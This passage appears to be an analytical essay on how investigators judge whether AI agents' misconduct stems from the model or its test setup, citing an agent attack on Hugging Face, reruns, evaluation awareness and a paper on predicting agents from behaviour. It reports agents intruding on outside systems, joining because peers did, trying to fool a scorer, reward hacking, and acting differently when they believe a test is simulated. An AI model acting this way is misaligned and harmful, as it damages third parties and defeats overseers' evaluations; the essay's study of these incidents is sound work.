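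However, the disposition itself came partly from circumstances, because some training tasks were broken. Agents could finish those tasks only by improper means, and they earned a reward when they did. A model trained on many broken tasks may use such means even when a task works properly. Repairing the July test would therefore not remove the habit, and the effect of retraining would not last if the new training tasks had similar faults.

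### Rerunning an incident

An AI developer can test whether circumstances explain a model's conduct by rerunning the model with one instruction changed, whereas historians cannot test how Germany would have treated France in 1905 if Russia had not lost its fleet.

After the attack, OpenAI built a test that measures how often a model breaks into systems outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and standing instructions that customers get, rather than the simpler ones used for research. This is strong evidence that the setup matters, though OpenAI has an interest in the result, since it suggests that customers are much safer than the attack implied.

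The experiment also changed the harness and the instructions at the same time. Suppose the rate of misconduct fell from 20 per cent to 0.2 per cent. If the instructions caused the whole drop, another company could copy them into its own harness and get the same protection. If the harness and the instructions each cut the rate by a factor of ten, a company that copied only the instructions would still see misconduct in 2 per cent of runs. To find out, OpenAI would need to run the new instructions in the old harness and the old instructions in the new one.

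Reruns can also show that there is no single answer to whether the model or the test is to blame. In the hypothetical example below, two models take a faulty test and a repaired version of it.

| Runs with an intrusion | Faulty test | Repaired test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 20% | 0.2% |
| Model B | 3% | 0.1% |

If Model A takes the faulty test 100 times, it commits about 20 intrusions. Repairing the test would prevent nearly all of them, and replacing Model A with Model B would prevent 17. These numbers add up to far more than 20 because most of the intrusions required both the faulty test and Model A. The developer therefore can't meaningfully say what percentage the model caused, but can compare how many intrusions each remedy would prevent.

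Outsiders usually can't run such experiments. Wijk and colleagues could not query the internal model that led the attack, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either. So the hundredfold fall is weak evidence about that model unless OpenAI's experiments somehow included it. METR, the evaluation organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, had wanted investigators of such incidents to ask broader questions. According to The Decoder, these included whether an agent would have behaved worse in other circumstances and whether particular training runs had reinforced its conduct. The agreement with OpenAI left out both questions.

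The three investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although Sol was one of the models involved in the attack. They found that Sol often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they warn that their account may be too charitable as a result. A government would have a similar problem if it asked a rival's diplomats to summarise the rival's archives.

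Anthropic was discussing giving METR fuller access, including the chance to run the models involved. A government trying to judge a rival's secret military model could not expect such access.

Even a developer with full access could not ethically attack Hugging Face again, so it has to use a simulation. The simulation would have to include many agents, since many joined the attack because others were already taking part. One agent acknowledged that the attack was out of bounds and then reasoned "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Testing that agent alone would remove one of its two stated reasons for continuing.

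### When a model thinks it is in a test

A simulated rerun shows how a model would behave in a real situation only if the model responds to both in the same way. AISI says it "can't rule out" that models behaved differently in its sabotage tests because they knew they were being evaluated. A model that recognises a test might hold back, much as an expansionist state might leave a border post alone while it waits for a better opportunity.

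In a hacking exercise, believing that nothing is real can lead a model to do things it would otherwise consider wrong. Mythos 5 wrote in its reasoning that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because its systems gave the year as 2026, which was in fact correct. The software ran on 15 real systems before the site hosting it removed it.

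The two effects can make one model look better than it is in some tests and worse in others. Suppose a model attacks outsiders in 30 per cent of runs when it thinks they are simulated and in 2 per cent when it thinks they are real. In tests, it thinks they are simulated 90 per cent of the time, so it attacks in 27.2 per cent of runs. In real work, it wrongly thinks they are simulated 5 per cent of the time, so it attacks in 3.4 per cent. The attack rate in tests is eight times the real one, but nearly half of the real attacks occur when the model wrongly thinks that nobody will be harmed.

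If the model got better at telling reality from a test, those attacks would become rarer. But if it was holding back in other tests because it recognised them, the same improvement would make those tests less reliable.

Investigators also have trouble establishing what a model believed. According to AISI's technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. The written reasoning helps, but Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 each described their surroundings as real at one point and as part of an exercise at another. An investigator who quoted only one passage could present the same run as either a misunderstanding or a deliberate attack.

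Anthropic does not think the false belief excuses everything Mythos 5 did. The agent went to such lengths to publish its software that Anthropic thinks a human tester would probably have realised this was no longer an exercise. This applies Kelley's first question to people rather than to other models. If most human testers would have stopped, the faulty setup does much less to explain why the agent did not.

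### Two models that fit the same record

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that even a perfect record of an AI system's conduct in one setting, with no deception and no mistakes, may not show what the system would choose in another. The paper's example is an AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease, A and B. A patient's blood pressure affects how well each treatment works.

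The patients fall into five equally common kinds, which neither doctors nor observers can tell apart. Now suppose every patient also starts taking a drug that gives them good blood pressure. The AI's choice depends on what it thinks will happen to each kind of patient. The last two columns give two sets of beliefs it might have.

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure before the drug | Treatments that work before the drug | With the drug, on the first set of beliefs | With the drug, on the second set |
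|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | B | B | B |
| 2 | Poor | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Poor | A | B | A |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | B | A |

Before the drug, treatment A works for 40 per cent of patients and treatment B for 60 per cent. Both sets of beliefs fit these results exactly, including how well each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. With the drug, the first set implies that B will work for 80 per cent and A for 20 per cent, so the AI should choose B. The second implies that A will work for 80 per cent and B for 40 per cent, so it should choose A. They differ only about the patients who used to have poor blood pressure, because nobody has seen how those patients respond once it is good.

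A longer record from the old setting would not help, because more patients of the same kinds would produce the same results. The observer has to see the new setting or find out what the AI believes.

Their theorem gives the conditions under which an observer can still rule out a choice. The observer works out the best and worst results each treatment could have with the drug, given everything seen so far. Two fifths of the patients already had good blood pressure, and B worked for all of them, so its success rate with the drug must lie between 40 and 100 per cent. A worked for half of those with good blood pressure, so its success rate with the drug must lie between 20 and 80 per cent. The ranges overlap, so the AI could reasonably prefer either treatment.

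The observer can rule out a treatment only if its best possible result is worse than another treatment's worst possible result. This is more likely when the new setting resembles what the observer has usually seen. For example, suppose 90 per cent of patients already had good blood pressure, and B worked for 80 per cent of them and A for 30 per cent. With the drug, B would work for 72 to 82 per cent of all patients and A for 27 to 37 per cent, so an AI that wanted the best results would not choose A.

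Bellot and colleagues also show that whenever this condition fails, there are two sets of beliefs that fit the whole record but lead to opposite choices, as in the table.

The result assumes that the observer knows what the AI is trying to maximise and has seen the outcomes of each available choice. It also assumes that the drug changes blood pressure but nothing else about the disease. Finally, it assumes that the AI always chooses what it expects to work best and has correct beliefs about what each treatment does in the original setting.

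In a hacking test, the equivalent of the drug might be a switch from simulated targets to real ones. If nearly all the agent's past targets were simulated, its record leaves a very wide range of possible results for each choice, so the observer can rule out almost nothing. A rerun with real targets would narrow the ranges, but it could harm the targets' owners. A rerun with better imitations would help only if the agent mistook them for real targets.

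The assumption about correct beliefs is also doubtful, because false beliefs contributed to the intrusions. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked out how to produce the answers to their tasks, but thought the scoring system would read their records and reject answers obtained by cheating. Many joined the attack to learn how to fool that system. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI was using no such system, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers they already had. An observer who assumed the agents knew how OpenAI would score them would have seen no reason for them to attack anyone.
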